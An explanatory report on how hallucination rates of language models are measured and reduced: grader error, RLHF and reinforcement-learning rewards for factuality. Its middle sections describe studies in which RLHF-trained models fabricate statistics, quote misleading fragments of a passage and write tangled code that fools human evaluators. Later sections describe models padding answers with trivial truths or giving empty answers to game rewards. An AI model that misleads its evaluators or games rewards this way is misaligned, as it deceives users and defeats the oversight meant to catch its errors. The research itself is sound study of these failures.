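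### Summaries and answers from a document

For some tasks, faithfulness to the source is the right standard. If a model summarizes a contract and adds a payment deadline that the contract doesn't contain, the summary is wrong even if most contracts in the industry have that deadline.

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has ranked models on this kind of task since 2023. It gives each model a set of articles to summarize and tells it to use only the information in the article. Vectara's own grading model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. This rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

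By 2025 the leading models had similar scores at the top of the ranking. In November of that year, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and found hallucination rates "much higher than before". Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Vectara did not publish old and new rates side by side, so it is unclear how much any one model's rate rose. It also changed the prompt slightly, but attributes the rise to the harder articles.

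Counting errors by summary rather than by claim probably contributed as well. Vectara's rate is the share of summaries with at least one error, and a longer article allows a longer summary, with more chances for an error. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of lacking support, about 5% of summaries with five claims will contain an error, compared with 14% of those with fifteen. A model could therefore have a much higher rate on the new articles without making more errors per claim.

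Judging faithfulness is not easy for a program either. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of them at Vectara, began work on a new grader because they had seen limitations in existing ones.

Google's FACTS Grounding test includes requests other than summaries. In one example, the model receives a text on how US appeals courts have treated federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. The model is instructed to use only the text, though its training data may have included more about the case. Several language models grade each response in two stages (Jacovi et al., 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). They first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, then check whether the text fully supports the remaining responses. Without the first stage, a model could score well by writing one supported sentence that did not fulfil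 the request.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version of the test, which kept the same prompts but replaced the graders. If an unchanged model scores differently on the two versions, the graders are the most likely reason.

### How grader errors change a rate

A grader can accept a wrong answer or flag a correct one, and the effect on a hallucination rate follows from how often it does each. Let *r* be the true rate, *s* the share of errors that the grader catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. Among all answers, a fraction *r* are wrong and the grader flags *s* of those. The other 1 − *r* are correct and it flags *f* of them. Therefore

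observed rate = *r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *f*.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong. A grader that catches 80% of errors flags 32 of them. If it also flags 3% of the 960 correct answers, that adds about 29, so the observed error rate is 6.1% when the true rate is 4%. The table compares this model with two possible successors.

| | True rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
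|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 80% | 3% | 6.1% |
| New model makes half as many errors | 2% | 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| New model's errors are harder to notice | 4% | 50% | 3% | 4.9% |

The published rate falls by a quarter if the new model makes half as many errors, and by a fifth if it makes just as many but words them more convincingly. Someone who saw only the published rates would have little reason to suspect that the first model made half as many errors as the second.

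The formula can also be written as

observed rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) · *r*.

The published rate can't fall below the false-alarm rate *f*, so even a model that never made an error would have a published rate of 3% here. The grader also multiplies every real difference by *s* − *f*, or 0.77 in this example, making it look smaller. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, rising from 47% when the true rate is 4% to 65% when it is 2%.

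GPT-5-mini's results in the audit show how easily a grader's errors can go unnoticed in the overall hallucination rate. With the correctness prompt, it caught 84% of the hallucinations and flagged 12% of the correct answers. Its 66 misses and 58 false alarms nearly cancelled out, so its grades would have given a hallucination rate of 43.7%, very close to the true 44.6%. With the faithfulness prompt, they would have given 71.2%. But the cancellation depends on how common hallucinations are. With the same error rates on a model that hallucinated in only 4% of its answers, the observed rate would be about 14.5%.

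### Correcting a rate with human labels

If a tester knows *s* and *f*, solving the formula for *r* gives the true rate:

*r* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the old model above, this is (0.061 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 4%. To estimate *s* and *f*, the tester has people label a sample of answers that the grader has also labelled. The estimate of *s* is the share of human-identified errors that the grader flagged, and the estimate of *f* is the share of correct answers that it flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval that reflects the limited size of both the test and the human-labelled sample.

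That uncertainty can be large. A random sample of 500 human-labelled answers from the old model would contain about 20 errors and 480 correct answers. Estimating *s* and *f* from so few cases would leave the corrected rate uncertain by about two percentage points either way, no matter how many answers the grader processed. This is too imprecise to confirm a fall from 4% to 2%. Simply counting the errors in that sample would be slightly more precise.

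Using one labelled sample to correct the results of many models saves work, but it assumes that the grader is equally accurate on all of them. In the audit, GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt flagged 6% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers and 22% of Mistral-7B's. If both models had a true error rate of 4%, their observed rates would be about 9% and 24%, and a correction based on their pooled answers would leave much of that false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing a sample between models by default and advises testers to report how the grader's accuracy differs between them. It adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

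A correction also can't make up for a very poor grader. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all of Mistral-7B's hallucinations but also 98% of its correct answers, so *s* − *f* was only 0.02. The correction divides by this difference, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by 50.

The human labels must also use the definition the tester cares about. If people label answers by the faithfulness rule, a grader that uses the same rule may agree with them closely without measuring factual correctness. People can also label only the errors they notice, and errors are harder to notice when RLHF has made a model's wrong answers more convincing.

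## An experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

RLHF entered wide use with mixed evidence on whether it reduced hallucination. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback, the default for developers who used its service. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, at 21% against 41%. OpenAI also tested a version of InstructGPT from before the RLHF stage, which made up information less often than either model. Two years later, an experiment with paid evaluators found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to recognize.

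### What RLHF added to InstructGPT

About 40 contractors wrote the example responses for InstructGPT and supplied the rankings for its reward model. They also marked whether a response made up information on closed-domain tasks such as summarizing, where the user's text contains everything the response needs. The result is a response-level rate for failures of faithfulness. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the model, gives the rate for all three versions, along with scores on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

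| | GPT-3 | Trained on examples only | InstructGPT (examples and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Training on the examples produced the whole fall in hallucination, to the middle figure of 7.8%, and RLHF then more than doubled the rate. The first and last figures are therefore not proof that RLHF halves hallucination, though people often read them that way. The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper gives 21%, but both are more than twice 7.8%.

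The contractors still preferred the RLHF model's responses to those of the examples-only model. One likely reason is that OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. If RLHF also made the responses longer, that alone could have raised the rate.

RLHF improved factual correctness on TruthfulQA, although it reduced faithfulness on another test. With the standard prompt, the largest examples-only model gave truthful answers to 51.5% of the questions, but only 27.1% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so nearly half of its truthful answers were uninformative. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues report 71.2% and 68.9%.

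### Two tasks with short deadlines

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading people that it has succeeded. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's judgments with the correct answers.

The first task was reading comprehension. Each question in the QuALITY dataset concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct. The second task was programming. The model wrote a Python program for a problem from the APPS dataset, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

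Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first trained them on examples and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts about arguments for answers to such questions.
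- For programming, a simple check of whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward was modeled on people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the program's true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

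The team then hired 35 freelancers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, it hired 10 engineering and computer science students. All had passed a trial round. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. The team paid more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task.

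Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program. They could consult the whole reading passage, but a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Those judging programs could write and run their own tests.

### More approval without more accuracy

True accuracy barely increased under any of the three rewards. Approval, the share of outputs that evaluators thought were probably correct, rose every time:

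| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators passed | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from the two versions failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

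Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes on the RLHF model's outputs, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. The evaluators also tried at least as hard on those outputs. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

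Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy then improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

### Invented statistics and tangled programs

The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted more errors. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and RLHF made them more convincing. In an argument about open-access publishing, the model made up a study with precise economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

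The RLHF model also quoted real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotations. It contradicted itself less than the earlier version, whose arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Evaluators easily caught that mistake.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. After RLHF they had fewer helper functions (small, named parts that do one job) and more complicated nested logic. Evaluators found them hard to follow and relied more on their own tests, which many of them passed. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organized and the evaluator found the fault.

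Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

### Why training favours the errors that raters miss

None of this requires a model to intend to deceive. It is enough that raters catch some kinds of error more often than others.

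Suppose a model answers 100 questions but can get only 60 right. Of the 40 wrong answers, 20 contain obvious errors, such as self-contradictory arguments, and 20 contain subtle ones, such as invented statistics. A rater approves all the correct answers, 20% of those with obvious errors and 60% of those with subtle errors.

In a simple form of training, the developer keeps only the approved answers and teaches the model to make errors in the same proportions. The rater approved 4 obvious errors and 12 subtle ones. After one round, then, a quarter of the model's 40 errors are obvious and three quarters are subtle. The table continues for another round:

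| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors that the rater passes | Error rate according to the rater | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| After one round | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| After two rounds | 4 | 36 | 56% | 17.6% | 40% |

The model is no more accurate than before, but its error rate appears to have fallen by more than a quarter. A tester who used the formula for grader error with the rater's original catch rate of 60% would correct the last figure to only 29%.

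If the rater misses a share *m*<sub>s</sub> of subtle errors and *m*<sub>o</sub> of obvious ones, each round multiplies the ratio of subtle to obvious errors by *m*<sub>s</sub>/*m*<sub>o</sub>, which is 3 in this example. The shift therefore depends on how much more often the rater misses subtle errors than obvious ones. A rater who misses half of every kind of error causes no shift, while one who misses 2% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones multiplies the ratio by 5 each round, despite letting far fewer errors through.

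Abstentions can disappear in the same way. If the rater approves of "I don't know" only 30% of the time, the ratio of subtle errors to abstentions doubles every round.

Training favors correct answers over both kinds of error because this rater always approves them. If the model sometimes answered the 40 hard questions correctly, training would make it do so more often, and accuracy would rise. Subtle errors dominate where the model cannot find the right answer or the rater cannot recognize it. In real RLHF, developers also usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so training changes the model less than in this example.

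### A rerun with the whole passage

The main dispute about the experiment became whether the model could have found the right answer. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two problems with the reading task that the original paper does not mention.

First, the reward models never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward truth. Second, the model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. In a reproduction of the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

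Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the reading result does not describe RLHF in general. With the passage available, telling the truth was the easier way to earn a high reward, and the model learned to do it. It is less clear which change mattered most. When the researchers cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text matters a lot. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so the missing text cannot be its only cause, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to the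 two problems.

They did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody measured how convincing the new model's remaining errors were. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. The original code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This is a smaller flaw than hiding most of the passage, and the programming result is probably the more reliable of the two.

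The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because human raters often cannot check an answer against a long source either. This is partly convincing for factual questions. A rater who compares two answers about an obscure botanist without looking anything up is much like a reward model without the passage. But if a developer's raters have the source and use it, the result should be closer to the rerun's. The human evaluators in the original study had the full passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers, so access to a source helps little if raters have no time to read it.

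### Confidence before and after RLHF

RLHF may also affect a model's confidence in its answers and how confident it sounds. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of several exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so RLHF had hardly changed the model's knowledge. But it made calibration worse, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence of a general problem with this kind of training.

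There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that, based on a model's training data, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining penalizes any mismatch with the text, so the model does best by giving A and B those same probabilities. In reinforcement learning with 1 point for a right answer, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points on average. Always choosing A earns 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) predict good calibration only after pretraining or training on examples. Their theory gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out.

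The lost calibration may be recoverable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model tuned with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. A higher temperature spreads a model's probabilities more evenly. With two possible answers, for example, this adjustment turns a probability of 95% into about 76%. The model had kept much of its information about which answers were doubtful, but its probabilities were too extreme. The paper cautions that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment could not repair. The adjustment also changes only the probabilities, which most users don't see.

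Reward models are also biased by wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic phrases 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. Human raters showed a similar dislike of hedging but no preference for emphasis, so the model may have learned its bias from people. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models more directly by attaching a high or a low confidence score to the same response. They consistently preferred the version with the high confidence score, even when the response was the worse of a pair. Rewarding a model for sounding sure gives it little incentive to tell users which of its answers are doubtful.

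Studies of newer models mostly agree, with some complications. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the chat format.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. The measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. More reinforcement learning lowered the error from 0.163 to 0.135, while training on examples lowered it to 0.034.

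### Automatic checks and assisted raters

Wen's models were small even in 2024, and today's are far more capable. A stronger model can answer more questions correctly, which should favour accuracy, but it may also make subtler errors. Wen and colleagues note that they tested only two kinds of task, asked evaluators only for right-or-wrong verdicts and did not compare evaluators of different ability.

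Developers also rely more on automatically checked rewards, which a persuasive argument cannot influence but which can still have gaps. The programming reward in Wen's experiment was an automatic check, and some programs passed its two easy tests but failed harder ones. When the reward required a program to pass every test, accuracy improved and evaluators became better calibrated. How well an automatic check works therefore depends on what its tests cover, and few factual questions have a complete set of tests. Some developers instead reward factual accuracy claim by claim.

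Automatic checks do not prevent overconfidence either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Tülu 3 8B, an open model, through each stage of its training and counts confident hallucinations, which are wrong answers to which the model assigned high confidence. The rate was about 0.3% in the pretrained model and about 2.8% after a stage that trained the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last stage, which used automatically checked rewards, raised the rate by another 37%, to 3.83%. The final model made 852 confident hallucinations, and its rate was 13.7 times that of the pretrained model. These are still a small share of the total, and differences in answer length between the versions can complicate comparisons of confidence.

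Another model can also help raters by criticizing an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite case. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies the last method to training in which a model supplies the feedback. In the example above, such help reduces the shift towards subtle errors only if it narrows the gap between the detection rates for obvious and subtle errors. Help that mainly catches more of the obvious errors would widen that gap. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of assisted raters had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

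The most direct test for current models would be to repeat the human study with versions from before and after RLHF, and give evaluators the sources and enough time to read them. Outside researchers could already do this with Tülu 3, because a version from each stage of its training is public.

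## Experiments that reward a model for being factual

Developers can also make factual accuracy part of the reward. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Hallucination rates typically fell by a third or more. In short answers, most of the drop came from models declining to answer. In long answers, some rewards taught models to add true statements that the prompt didn't call for.

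### Rewarding only the right answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding only correct answers affects abstention. They trained four small models on about 40,000 mathematics competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but in the standard training this reply earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

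The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer. They made some of these by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so it no longer has a single solution. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Song and colleagues call any answer to such a question a hallucination, so they are not using the word here to mean a false statement about the world.

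Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

To repair this, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and changed the reward to

*r* = 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem,

*r* = 1 for "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem,

*r* = 0 for anything else.

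The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the two kinds of training.

| | Word problems, standard | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, standard | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
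| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points. On a set of 40 contest problems, three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points. Faulty training questions may have caused some of the loss, because about 13% of the altered problems the researchers checked by hand did not meet their standard for unanswerable questions.

The results on factual questions are less impressive than they look, because a model that said "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics and physics would have done just as well. The factual questions were all unanswerable, such as "where are all aliens located?", and the solvable problems in the tests came from those two subjects.

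### Three values instead of two

Most factual questions do have an answer, and the right time to abstain depends on what the model knows. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL* (a different team from the makers of LongFact), put abstention between a correct answer and a wrong one:

*r* = +1 if the answer is correct,

*r* = 0 if the model abstains,

*r* = −1 if the answer is wrong.

These values match the net score in AA-Omniscience, so the confidence threshold is again 50%.

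The team trained its models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as did most other teams. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and two abstain. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, all four responses have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. If two responses are correct, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is +0.25, so training makes abstention less likely.

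Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without documents found by search. The abstention figures come from subtracting the correct and wrong answers from the total.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No documents, two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
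| Documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Documents, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Documents, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

This is close to the experiment missing from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. The same model, trained on the same questions, stopped abstaining under right-or-wrong scoring and abstained far more when a wrong answer scored lower than "I don't know". This directly supports the paper's claim that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, at least for small models.

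Without documents, the model gave fewer wrong answers only because it abstained more often, and it also gave slightly fewer correct answers. With documents, correct answers rose by 7.8 points, which accounted for about a third of the drop in wrong answers. The two-valued reward raised correct answers even more, so the gain probably came from practice at using documents rather than from the reward for abstaining.

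On one kind of question, comparisons such as "Which is larger, A or B?", correct answers replaced most of the wrong ones. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so the share of correct answers must have risen from about 50% to 69%.

TruthRL also varied the reward for abstaining in the runs with documents. With a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. With a reward of +0.5, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong, but correct answers fell to 50.5%. A developer can thus lower the hallucination rate, within limits, by changing this reward.

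### True statements that nobody asked for

A long answer needs a different reward, since it can be partly right. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim-by-claim checking against web searches. Let *F* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the total number of claims. Their reward is

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* · log(1 + *F*) + *μ* · *B*,

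or −1 if the response does not follow the required format. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. The numbers *λ* and *μ* set the weights of detail and relevance.

The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples and then trained it with GRPO, using different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, including LongFact. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

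| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

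Rewarding detail as well as precision produced the highest precision but the worst answers. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it lowered the hallucination rate by almost five points but slightly raised the number of unsupported claims. The rate fell because the model made eight more true claims per answer, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that many of these were general statements with little bearing on the question. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early run, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

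The relevance term reduces the gain from such padding. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, and the model adds 20 trivial truths. The precision term rises from 30/41 to 50/61, a gain of 0.088. If the padding makes the answer lose the comparison with the original model, the reward drops by *μ*, which is 0.1, so the total falls slightly. With *λ* at 0.1, however, the 20 truths add another 0.050 for detail (with natural logarithms), so padding increases the total reward even when the answer loses the comparison. This matches the last row of the table, where the win rate drops below 50%.

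The version with the highest win rate has no reward for detail and is the paper's main model. Compared with the original model, it made less than half as many unsupported claims per answer and more supported ones, so the improvement can't be entirely due to shorter answers or to supported claims diluting the unsupported ones. This does not show that the model gained knowledge, because it may instead have become better at selecting which stored information to include.

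*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a related problem with rewards for completeness. Its predecessor learned mainly from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10 that reflects its importance. If *w* is a criterion's weight and *a* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

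*R* = (sum of all *w* · *a* − sum of the negative weights) / (sum of the absolute weights).

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 2 for mentioning a rare complication and −8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that only advises emergency care scores (10 + 8)/20, or 0.9, because avoiding the drug earns 8 points. It can improve only by mentioning the rare complication. Weighting criteria by importance ties the reward to what matters to the patient, and a fact unrelated to any criterion earns nothing. But once a model meets the common criteria, it can raise its score only by meeting rarer ones, and according to *Baichuan-M3*, the earlier model added rarer clinical details that raised the risk of hallucination.

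The newer model's training therefore includes a separate check of each claim against medical sources. To save time, the check reuses earlier verdicts on claims with similar meanings, which cuts outside searches by about 85%. Reusing verdicts can treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same, according to the report, which describes a further step to reduce such errors.

### One contradiction and the reward is lost

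Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave up partial credit. Their method, called Binary RAR (for retrieval-augmented reward), fetches passages from web pages collected in advance and asks a language model whether they contradict anything in the response:

*r* = 1 if the model finds no contradiction,

*r* = 0 if it finds at least one.

To see how this differs from rewarding precision, suppose an answer has ten independent claims, eight that are each 98% likely to be true and two that are each 50% likely, and that the check catches every error.

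| Answer | Expected precision | Chance of earning the binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight safe claims and two doubtful ones | 88% | 21% |
| The same, with ten trivial truths added | 94% | 21% |
| Only the eight safe claims | 98% | 85% |

Padding raises precision but not the binary reward. Dropping the two doubtful claims quadruples the binary reward but raises precision by only about a tenth. The binary reward therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to leave out claims it is unsure of.

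Rewarding a model for being factual encourages it to say nothing, since an empty answer contradicts no document. The main safeguard is the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as large prevented this.

They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore, the claim-by-claim measure that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had built on. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests.

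| Qwen3-8B | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, unsupported share of claims | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| PopQA, wrong share of all questions | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, wrong share of all questions | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR and VeriScore did almost equally well on long answers, but training with VeriScore made general answers much worse. Some answers from the VeriScore-trained model made only broad statements that were hard to get wrong. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, with a cutoff of 0.5, did not solve the problem. Binary RAR's advantage therefore seems to depend on both judging the response as a whole and giving no partial credit.

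The researchers' rule was to stop training when any general test score fell by more than 10%, which would itself help preserve the model's other skills. But the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the rule cannot fully explain the results.

### What became of the wrong answers

PopQA consists of short factual questions, and GPQA of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On both, Binary RAR mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". Chen, Asai and colleagues report that 20% to 50% of formerly wrong answers changed in this way. Their totals suggest a higher share, because wrong answers fell by 62% on PopQA and 43% on GPQA while correct answers also fell slightly. The reported range may be a share of all questions instead, since wrong answers fell by 44 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

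The published totals don't show what happened to each question. The next table gives one possible set of changes that fits the PopQA totals, rounded to 100 questions.

| Before training | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Abstained afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong | 2 | 27 | 42 | 71 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total afterwards | 18 | 27 | 55 | 100 |

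Here 42 wrong answers and four correct ones become abstentions, and two wrong answers become correct. The training changed the model's knowledge little. When the researchers told it to make its best guess on every question, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards.

The change can still help the user a lot. Before training, the model answers 91 questions and gets 71 wrong, so someone who trusts it is misled most of the time. Afterwards, it answers 45 and gets 27 wrong. The user avoids 42 wrong answers but loses four correct ones, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good. The user can also see from the abstentions which questions to look up. If a web search then correctly answered 80% of the 46 questions the model newly abstained on, the user would have about 37 more correct answers.

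After the training, 60% of the remaining answers are still wrong, so they are not reliable. A user who cannot look anything up also loses four correct answers and gets only silence on the rest in return.

Much the same happened in long answers. On a test that asks for biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography had about 5 unsupported claims instead of 21. The trained model sometimes stated that it was unsure about a person or a fact. This is more useful to the reader than leaving a claim out, because the reader can't tell from the text that an omitted claim is missing.

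### Models that stop answering

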